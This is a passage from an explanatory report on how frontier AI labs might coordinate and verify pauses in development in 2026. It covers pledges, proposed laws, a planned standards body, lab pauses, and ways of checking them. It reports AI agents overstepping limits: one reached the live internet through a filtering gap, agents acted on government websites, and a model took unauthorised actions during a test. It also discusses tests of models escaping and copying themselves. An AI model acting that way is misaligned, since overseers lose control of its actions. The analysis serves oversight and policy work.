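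The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed a month later. Its 1,171 signatories wrote that industry, government and society might need "the option to buy time", but they asked only for tools that would make this possible, not for a pause.

That restraint is probably why people who disagree about pausing could all sign. Amodei, who considers a pause undesirable, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leo Gao of OpenAI also signed, and wrote in a personal comment that the world is in a "deadly race" and must coordinate to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. About a week after the statement, Lifland and colleagues proposed tentative rules for US labs to reduce the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe.

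Individual researchers could avoid the risk of stopping alone by signing a conditional pledge, in which each promises to stop certain work only if enough others promise the same. Economists call this an assurance contract. Suppose four labs employ 1,000 people who train frontier models, and the pledge takes effect once 600 have signed, including at least half of those at each lab. If only 550 sign, nobody has to stop, and a trusted outsider who holds the list never has to reveal the names. Once both conditions are met, all the signers stop on the same day.

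The main attraction of such a pledge is that it doesn't depend on the companies agreeing with one another. But 600 people would have to agree in advance on what would trigger a walkout and what would end it. The pledge would also become less effective over time. A lab whose researchers walk out can hire others or give more of the work to AI, and the better AI becomes at research, the less a walkout would slow the lab down, so the pledge would be least effective when researchers were most worried.

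### Amodei's two essays

In September Amodei proposed a three-step plan. Outside evaluators would work inside each lab with access close to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, with government support where the law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

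Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023, when thousands of people called for one. He thought nobody could have used the time well, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act for themselves. Studying them for those dangers would have been like studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. Whether labs could use the time well is a reasonable test for any pause, because a lab with no work planned for the extra months gains little from them.

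The September plan specified no trigger, length or penalty. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors matter only because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. He added that Amodei was worried about AI, but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

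The second essay, in November, partly answers Karpf, because Amodei asks for a law. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) summarises its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever a frontier model begins training or internal use, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government, or testers it licenses, would test models and could block both their release and their training.
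- Outside evaluators would work inside the labs.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- The government would block the training or release of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety.

Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws. He also wants regulation in addition to liability, which Sacks considers enough on its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei on both points, but thinks Anthropic's idea of good practice, which it hopes rivals will copy, is "woefully inadequate".

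There is already disagreement over which companies the law would cover. Sacks complained that a threshold of 10²⁵ training calculations could catch smaller developers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) points out that Anthropic's June framework would cover a company only if it also had more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

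### The speed limit

The compulsory wait is the most original part of the November essay. Amodei proposes an initial 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. Anthropic has voluntarily begun with 14 days as an experiment. During the wait, its staff may not use a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable, but they may use it for safety and security work if they judge it safe to run internally.

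Of these designs, this one most resembles an embargo. It starts when training ends, so nobody has to find a danger or persuade a rival that it is real, and it ends on a known date. But each lab waits on its own schedule, and someone must still decide whether a model is enough of an advance to require a wait. For now, Anthropic makes that decision about its own models.

The length of a pause matters a great deal. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls 14 days so inadequate that it nearly left Häggström speechless. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing is to stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI would need six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off to reach the capabilities he fears. A 14-day pause for each generation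 would total 84 days, while pauses of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months.

Even those totals are too high, because the lab continues its research with the previous model during the wait. If the new model would make research go twice as fast, a 14-day wait delays the lab by only seven days of progress at the new speed. Over six generations that is 42 days, or six to nine months with the proposed waits of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes the gap between those proposed waits and Anthropic's own 14 days as a sign of pressure from investors. Amodei defends the 14 days by arguing that even a short wait prevents a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and says Anthropic may lengthen it.

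Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the decision. The company moved more than 100 people to alignment, security and related work, while smaller research projects continued. Amodei considers six weeks a long time in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay will last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Anthropic both sets this condition for restarting and judges whether it has been met.

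### What a government could require

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would let government officials block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer (December 2026). The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

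A limit on growth would need the same measure of speed that a voluntary slowdown lacks, though a regulator could at least impose the limit on every American lab at once. The larger problem is that most of the bill's provisions would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress had passed it in early December 2026, they would not have started until the middle of 2028. In September, Amodei worried about what a swarm of AI agents could do within 6 to 12 months. For that period, labs would have to rely on an agreement among themselves.

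### Sixty days, four labs

Suppose Elm, Fir, Hazel and a fourth lab, Oak, have signed contracts with one auditor, as Alaga and Schuett recommend. The auditor tests whether a model can break into a computer outside the lab and copy itself there. If the model succeeds in more than four of 20 attempts, all four labs pause for 60 days.

| Day | What happens | What vendors would do in an embargo | What the labs would have to invent |
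|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Elm's half-trained model succeeds 7 times. Elm objects that a mistake in the test explains three of them. | Run the exploit again and see whether it works | A way to settle a disputed result, since four successes would not be enough |
| 1 | The auditor warns Fir, Hazel and Oak. | Tell every vendor whose product has the flaw | A limit on what rivals learn about Elm's model |
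| 2 | Fir's model succeeds twice, and Hazel's and Oak's never do. | Excuse the vendors whose products don't have the flaw | A reason for the other three to stop as well |
| 3 | All four halt their large training runs. | Keep selling, and keep working on everything else | A list of what may continue |
| 25 | A newspaper reports the pause. | Publish the patches early | A reply, since there is no patch to publish |
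| 50 | Elm's retrained model never succeeds in 20 attempts. | Compare the old code with the new | A standard for how much testing is enough |
| 60 | The pause reaches its last day. | Publish together, ready or not | A rule for what happens if Elm's model isn't safe |

The two agreements begin to differ on day 2. Like AMD with Meltdown, Hazel and Oak have nothing to fix, since their models are harmless by the same test. But if they carry on, they will overtake Elm and may build the same ability in a few months. The pause works only if labs that have done nothing wrong also stop, and they will want to know why they should lose 60 days over Elm's problem.

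### What may continue

On day 3 of a pause, the labs have thousands of expensive chips with nothing to train. Alaga and Schuett relay the advice that labs should plan other uses for their computers in advance and avoid promising release dates. The simplest use is to serve more customers, which would also recover some of the cost of the pause. Labs can also continue security work and tests of existing models.

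Research on better training methods is much harder to classify because researchers do much of it in small experiments that look the same from outside whether the aim is safety or capability. Suppose better methods account for half of the labs' usual progress and larger training runs for the other half. If work on methods continues at full speed, the 60-day pause delays the labs by only about 30 days. The labs would also put everything they had learned into their first training runs after the restart, and models could improve in a sudden jump, as Alaga and Schuett warn.

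If the contract bans methods research too, the auditor has to watch thousands of small experiments, and the ban will probably catch some of the safety work that the pause was for. Compliance with a ceiling on the size of any single experiment would be easier to check, though the ceiling would still let through good ideas that need little computing power. Restricting the use of models raises a similar problem, because an older model that helps Elm's researchers write safety tools could also suggest a better way to train. Anthropic's 14-day rule separates these uses by purpose, which the company can judge far more easily than a rival could.

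### When work can start again

Elm's clean result on day 50 is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that broke out in 5% of attempts would still have about a 36% chance of getting through 20 attempts without a success. After 300 clean attempts, the auditor could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. But even at a 1% rate, if Elm ran 1,200 agents at once, as OpenAI did in July, and each made one attempt, it should expect 12 to escape. Elm may also have trained its model on tasks very like the auditor's, so the auditor would need tests that Elm had never seen. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting a higher bar for restarting than for pausing, with harder and more varied tests.

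Suppose Elm's model fails the harder test on day 60. A security embargo would end on its set date and users could then protect themselves, but resuming training of a dangerous model on schedule would protect nobody. If the pause instead lasts until Elm's model passes, the other three labs would depend on the skill and honesty of a competitor that may be in no hurry. Alaga and Schuett expect the labs whose models passed to want to resume first.

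A compromise that let each lab restart when its own model passed would punish the lab that reported a problem. Fir, Hazel and Oak would go back to work on day 60, and Elm would wait alone while they caught up or pulled ahead. That seems fair to the three labs that passed, but the next lab to get a worrying result would have a strong reason to dispute it or avoid running the test. Elm could hardly have agreed to the auditor if it had expected to wait alone.

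A less damaging rule might let all four labs resume training on day 60 but require Elm to keep the model that failed locked away until it passed. The auditor would test every new model at several points during training. Elm would lose the money it had spent on one model but stay in the competition. However, Elm's next model could develop the same ability within weeks, and the auditor would then have to call another pause. The three other labs might accept one 60-day pause but probably not four in a year, and the test results could not rule out that many.

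## What AI companies have agreed and done so far

By early December 2026, no group of labs had signed anything like the contract that Elm, Fir, Hazel and Oak would need. The leading companies had called for slower development, begun planning a standards body, paused parts of their own work and signed a one-page accord at the White House. Very little of this would help a lab decide whether it could safely hold back.

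### Promises before 2026

The first well-known call for a joint pause came from outside the companies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale technological risks, published an open letter asking every lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose one if the labs didn't act quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, who launched the AI company xAI (now SpaceXAI) a few months later. No leading lab stopped. The letter proposed a length and a rough threshold for the pause, but nobody who could bring the labs together had offered to do so.

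At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that was closer to a pause agreement. They agreed to publish thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The signers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them, and if one company stopped, the others had no duty to do the same.

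Some companies later qualified such promises in their safety policies. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to handle them. Anthropic dropped that commitment in early 2026. PC Gamer quoted the new policy's argument that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

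OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework of the same year noted that its measures would protect society only if other developers took similar ones. It is reasonable for a lab to make its restraint depend on its rivals' restraint, as a player would in an assurance game. But these clauses mostly give a lab a reason to do less when a rival is careless, without obliging it to do more when a rival pauses. A lab that can't see what its rivals are doing can also assume the worst and relax its own safeguards.

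### From Davos to 12 September

The heads of two leading labs discussed slowing AI development at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would favour a pause if every company and country took part. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also wanted a slower pace but doubted that it was possible while China was competing. Days later, Amodei published an essay on AI's risks. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

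In June, Anthropic asked for a verifiable way for AI companies to slow down together, and supported the request with figures about its own coding. Quartz (2026) reported that Claude was contributing more than 80% of the company's new code, and that engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as two years earlier.

The staff statement was published on 28 July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Besides Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, the signatories included Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the ability to pause later, not a pause now. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies within hours (Nolan, 2026,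 *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Musk, by contrast, had deliberately stayed out of such calls.

Pressure grew in early September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Fifty-one days before the midterm elections, members of Congress begged the Speaker to keep the House in session and act on AI.

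According to Berkowitz's timeline, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. US Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. An hour later Musk quoted it on X and wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. that the labs needed to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

The four men took nine hours to agree, while the Meltdown companies took five months to hold their first joint meeting. But the four men had agreed only that an essay was broadly right, which they could do without giving anything up. Four days later, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that nobody had named a forthcoming model that would be delayed as a result.

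Altman said on the same day that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. He also promised to follow Anthropic in allowing embedded evaluators. ABC News reported his view that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down.

On 30 November, ten months after Davos, the two companies again published on the same day but still made their proposals separately. Amodei released his second essay, and OpenAI released *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

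### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The leading labs' plan for a standards body began in July, when Hassabis proposed a new American organisation to test the strongest models before public release. He wanted the industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need scarce experts and a great deal of computing power. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the three companies were already discussing a joint body before Amodei's September essay. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September.

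The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, funded by its members, that regulates American stockbrokers. Most firms that sell securities to the public must by law belong to it. FINRA writes rules, examines its members, and can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees its work.

The labs at first also wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled because too few officials in the Trump administration backed a draft executive order. President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI's dangers as "hoaxes". The companies then decided to proceed without the government. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the standards body by the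 end of the year or early in 2027. They were still considering candidates for chief executive, and the body's name was tentative.

The Authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has explained how it would enforce any of this. The reports also don't make clear whether Meta, Microsoft, smaller companies or foreign labs could join the three founders. SpaceXAI isn't a founder, although Musk endorsed Amodei's essay.

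Successful conveners of security embargoes could put those who stayed away at a disadvantage, but the Authority seems to have little power to do the same. A broker that FINRA expels loses most of its business, but a lab that ignored the Authority's standards could keep selling its models unless large customers, insurers or a later law required the Authority's approval. FINRA's power comes mainly from brokers' legal duty to join, so copying its structure would not give the Authority similar power unless labs had the same duty.

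The Authority does better on shared evidence. If Elm's model failed a common test and a certified auditor confirmed the result, Fir and Hazel would not have to rely on Elm's own account. But tests before release would miss some of the worst behaviour of 2026, such as the Hugging Face attack, which happened during an internal test, and OpenAI's September incident, which happened during training. Incident reporting could fill that gap if it covered incidents inside the labs as well as those that affect customers.

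The Authority would also have contacts at the labs, at least at its three founders, which already have a working group. Other labs would have no such contacts until they joined, and they can't yet tell what joining would require. The Linux distributors publish nine conditions for membership and debate applications in public, but the Authority has published nothing comparable. Its founders could learn from ICASI, which spent 13 years as a small group of large vendors before it handed over to a broader organisation.

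The reported plan gives the Authority no role in calling a pause, setting its length or deciding when it ends. The Authority might one day become the mutual auditor that Alaga and Schuett preferred, since it would already have the tests and the auditors. For now, the plan is to set standards, all of which labs could meet without slowing development.

### What the companies slowed

Labs did stop some work in 2026, though each acted alone. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's first pause. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research machines for any task that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, on its latest models intended for release.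 When it published the account on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, though smaller ones continued. The new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

OpenAI found early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the level OpenAI's framework calls "Critical". On 7 August it slowed work on Astra, as the framework required, and told the White House that it would delay the release. This is the clearest case of a written company policy slowing a model's development.

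Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models after two incidents it reported in late July. In one, its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic also built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test, and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on 20 September. According to the company's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an agent in training that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the filtering of domain names, reached the live internet and used a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government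 sites* (2026) reports that the wider pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites. The company expected to have to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged.

Anthropic began delaying its next model in November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had decided it needed better alignment and security before training the next generation. It particularly wanted to better secure the model's weights, the numerical settings a thief would need to copy the model.

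| Work that stopped | How long | What prompted it | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | The Hugging Face attack | 18 August, after the two weeks were over |
| OpenAI's planned progress on Astra | Less than a month before OpenAI announced the model | Signs of dangerous hacking ability | 7 August, at the start |
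| Anthropic's training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July | Around 1 September |
| OpenAI's training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Reportedly 11 days | An agent reached the internet | 25 September, within hours |
| Anthropic's first stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks | No particular incident | 30 November, after the delay had begun |

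Nearly all of this comes from the companies, and outsiders have confirmed much less about the pauses than about the incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI both brought in METR to review what their agents had done. OpenAI announced its September pause with conditions for restarting but no date, so the 11-day figure is less certain than the others.

The last column of the table matters most for coordination, because a lab can't match a rival's pause if it learns of it only after the rival has resumed work. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic were probably both holding back part of their training at the same time, but Anthropic's customers and competitors found out weeks later. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune that the pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad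 hoc decisions. Advance notice of the dates and the work affected would be an easy improvement, since a lab could give it without signing anything.

AI companies kept releasing new models and products throughout. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* appeared in early September, the day after OpenAI announced Astra. The company had slowed work on Astra less than four weeks before the announcement. On 29 September, four days after saying it had paused its most capable models, OpenAI launched many products, including a new personal assistant. Google, whose AI chief had also endorsed a slower pace, released its flagship Gemini 4 in the autumn. Neither Google DeepMind nor SpaceXAI is known to have paused anything comparable.

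None of this shows that the pauses were a sham, because pausing training doesn't delay a model that has already finished training, and customers might not notice any effect for months. Anthropic's November delay comes closest to meeting TechRadar's complaint, because a model that starts training in January instead of November will very probably come out later. Gangwar (2026) asked in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* whether anyone else would do the same.

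### What they have signed together

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, their main joint commitment of the year. "Super Intelligence" is the term Trump ordered the government to use in place of "AI". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely.

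*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, while Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who still advises Trump, wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord did not include slowing down, and a few days earlier Trump had told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

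The accord has the right parties. The companies of all four men who spoke up on 12 September signed it at the White House, whereas Google didn't sign November's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security and SpaceXAI isn't a member of the Frontier Model Forum. But the accord covers controls and audits, and the companies have no joint text about pace. No court enforces the promises behind security embargoes either, but a vendor finds out within hours if a rival publishes early. It would be much harder for one signer of the accord to find out that another's board was doing little oversight.

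The companies have come closest to matching commitments on embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to them on 12 September, Altman soon said that OpenAI would follow, and the accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. By late November Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators. In his second essay, Amodei attributes this kind of copying largely to competition for staff. He says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

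Setting an example may work for practices that barely slow a company down, such as giving evaluators badges and laptops. It is less likely to spread a long pause, because a company that slows down may also lose researchers who want to work on the newest models. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can set this kind of example, which encourages its rivals to race too. Yet Amodei accepts that a company can also set an example from second place.

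### Whether the calls serve the leaders

Several critics think the leading companies are asking for rules that would protect their position. On 12 September, Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the calls were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to turn regulation to their own advantage. The next day Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect.

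In August Siegler listed some explanations that cynics might offer for the pauses, including that the labs wanted to control their enormous spending before going public, or had run out of computing capacity. Siegler also took seriously the possibility that the labs were frightened by what they were seeing.

Amodei's first essay gives the critics some support. He wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a good reason for a leading lab to join, but it does not reassure a company like Cohere, which would like the leaders to lose some of their advantage.

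The companies can reply that slowing down has hurt them, and it has, though the harm is easy to overstate. OpenAI put off its stock market listing and accepted what it called great cost and delays to its research. Anthropic gave up at least six weeks of a lead that it usually measures in months. But while its listing was on hold, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, according to Ortutay. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not see losing six weeks as a disaster.

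Many of the people raising the alarm have little to gain from it. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic. Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, wrote on 14 September that AI had the potential to kill everyone. Over a thousand employees signed the July statement, though a slowdown could easily reduce the value of their shares. Some may be wrong about the danger, but a plot to keep out competitors doesn't explain why they are worried.

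Anthropic has also partly met Sacks's challenge by delaying its next model when no law or incident forced it to. OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of voluntary restraint, because they followed incidents that would have embarrassed any company into acting. Even so, a company that only wanted to shape regulation could have made its speeches and kept training.

The charge of self-interest applies more to the Standards Authority than to the pauses. A lab that slows only itself gives its competitors a chance to catch up. The Authority, run by three of the largest labs, would set tests and certify auditors for the whole industry, and it could impose costs that those three can afford and Cohere can't. Bill Gates has made a different objection, that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and outside control of the Authority would help with both. Gomez's complaint would be much weaker if smaller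 labs had seats on the body and its tests applied only to the most capable models. Hassabis's July proposal, which focused on the most powerful systems and called for an American national organisation, was closer to that than the version the labs are now planning without the government.

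## How a lab could check that its rivals have paused

Anyone can test a patch once an embargo ends, but a pause gives outsiders nothing to test. A lab that says it has paused is claiming that certain work isn't happening anywhere in the company, and an inspector who finds one idle data centre learns almost nothing about the others.

Most research on verification concerns treaties between states. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, examines ten methods, from satellite images and customs data to inspections and chips that report their own use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, concludes that six largely independent approaches could eventually serve as backups for one another, but that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies. Labs could adopt some of these methods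 without a treaty, and one is already in use.

### Evaluators inside the building

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic brought six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, into its offices in October 2026 and gave them company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators see this information and publish their conclusions.

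An evaluator with roughly an employee's access can read experiment plans, look at which jobs are running and talk to the people who run them. A lab would have to hide a large training run from much of its own staff to hide it from her. She might notice a breach of the pause within days or weeks, but she could still miss work at another site or on a partner's computers, or anything in a record the company declined to show her.

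The closest thing to a real trial took place at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, when METR set out to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, rather than whether it had paused. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equal to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that the data covered pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute and test scores for unreleased models.

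METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged the speedup to be about twofold, and it guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

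METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR had the right to say that Anthropic had done so. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason is fair in a race, but rival labs are the readers who would most need convincing in a pause, and the redactions kept this evidence from them.

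The access exposed at least one difference that only someone who had read both the public and private versions of the document could have caught. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In a separate paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

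Midway through METR's evaluation, Anthropic dropped a planned examination of how it split its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. This is the most discouraging detail for a pause, because inspectors would probably start with that question. Anthropic also turned down some requests for data, and METR could not search its systems freely, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). A company may refuse for ordinary commercial reasons, but its rivals can't tell those refusals from the ones that hide something. A pause agreement would have to list in advance the records an evaluator may always see, and treat a refusal to share them as a breach.

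### Counting chips and electricity

A lab's scheduling software already records which jobs ran on which chips and who started them. An outside accountant could add these up every month and compare the totals with an agreed limit, as Larsen and Dean's reallocation plan requires. No lab is known to let an outsider audit these records for this purpose. An audit would show a large shift in compute use within about a month.

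An audit of a lab's chip use would not easily detect a small training run. Suppose a lab called Elm has a million chips, and its next model needs 9 million chip-days of training, which is 100,000 chips running for 90 days. If Elm spread the run over a year, it would need only about 25,000 chips, or 2.5% of its total. An audit accurate to within 5% would miss that, and Elm could also label the run as safety research or customer service. The slower run would delay Elm's model, but training secretly through a year-long pause would still put Elm ahead of labs that had stopped.

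Electricity meters are harder to falsify than job labels and can show within hours that a whole site has gone idle. But a lab in a pause will probably keep serving customers on the same chips, so its total electricity use may hardly change. The pattern of use is more informative than the total. Engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia explain in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025) that chips in a large training run work in step, so the power they draw rises and falls together. Grid operators dislike these swings, and the engineers propose ways to smooth them, which would also remove the sign an inspector would look for.

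Records of chip sales can show whether a lab has a data centre it hasn't declared. Satellites can also help, since a site that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide while it is being built. These methods take months and would miss chips that were smuggled or rented through another company. They matter most for labs in countries that don't let inspectors in.

### Chips that keep their own log

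In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way around the small-run problem. Software built into each chip would occasionally store a hash of the model weights the chip was working on, and the lab would keep detailed training records. An inspector would later pick some chips, read their logs and ask the lab to show which declared model each hash came from, repeating part of the training if necessary. A chip serving customers would hold the hash of a known model, while a secret run would leave hashes the lab couldn't explain.

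The inspector needs to check only a small sample of chips. If 2.5% of Elm's chips had worked on a secret run and logged it, a random sample of 200 would include at least one of those chips 99% of the time. An inspector who took a sample every month would detect Elm's year-long run in the first month or two.

The full system is not in place. One component exists, in that Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can produce a signed statement that they are genuine and running approved software. But nobody has built the logging system at scale or shown that a lab with physical control of its chips couldn't tamper with it. The system would also cover only the chips on the inspector's list.

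### Numbers that labs publish

A lab can also publish measurements of its models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it does so. On 22 November OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Two days later METR published an outside analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which found that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since. At the new rate, OpenAI makes what used to be a year's progress on this measure in about seven weeks.

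*gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that the report should have started from a more ordinary explanation of the bend. In that account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of saved-up research at once and caught up on compute. If gw is right, a sudden improvement during a pause might only mean that a lab had finally used old ideas, and rivals would have a hard time telling that from secret new research.

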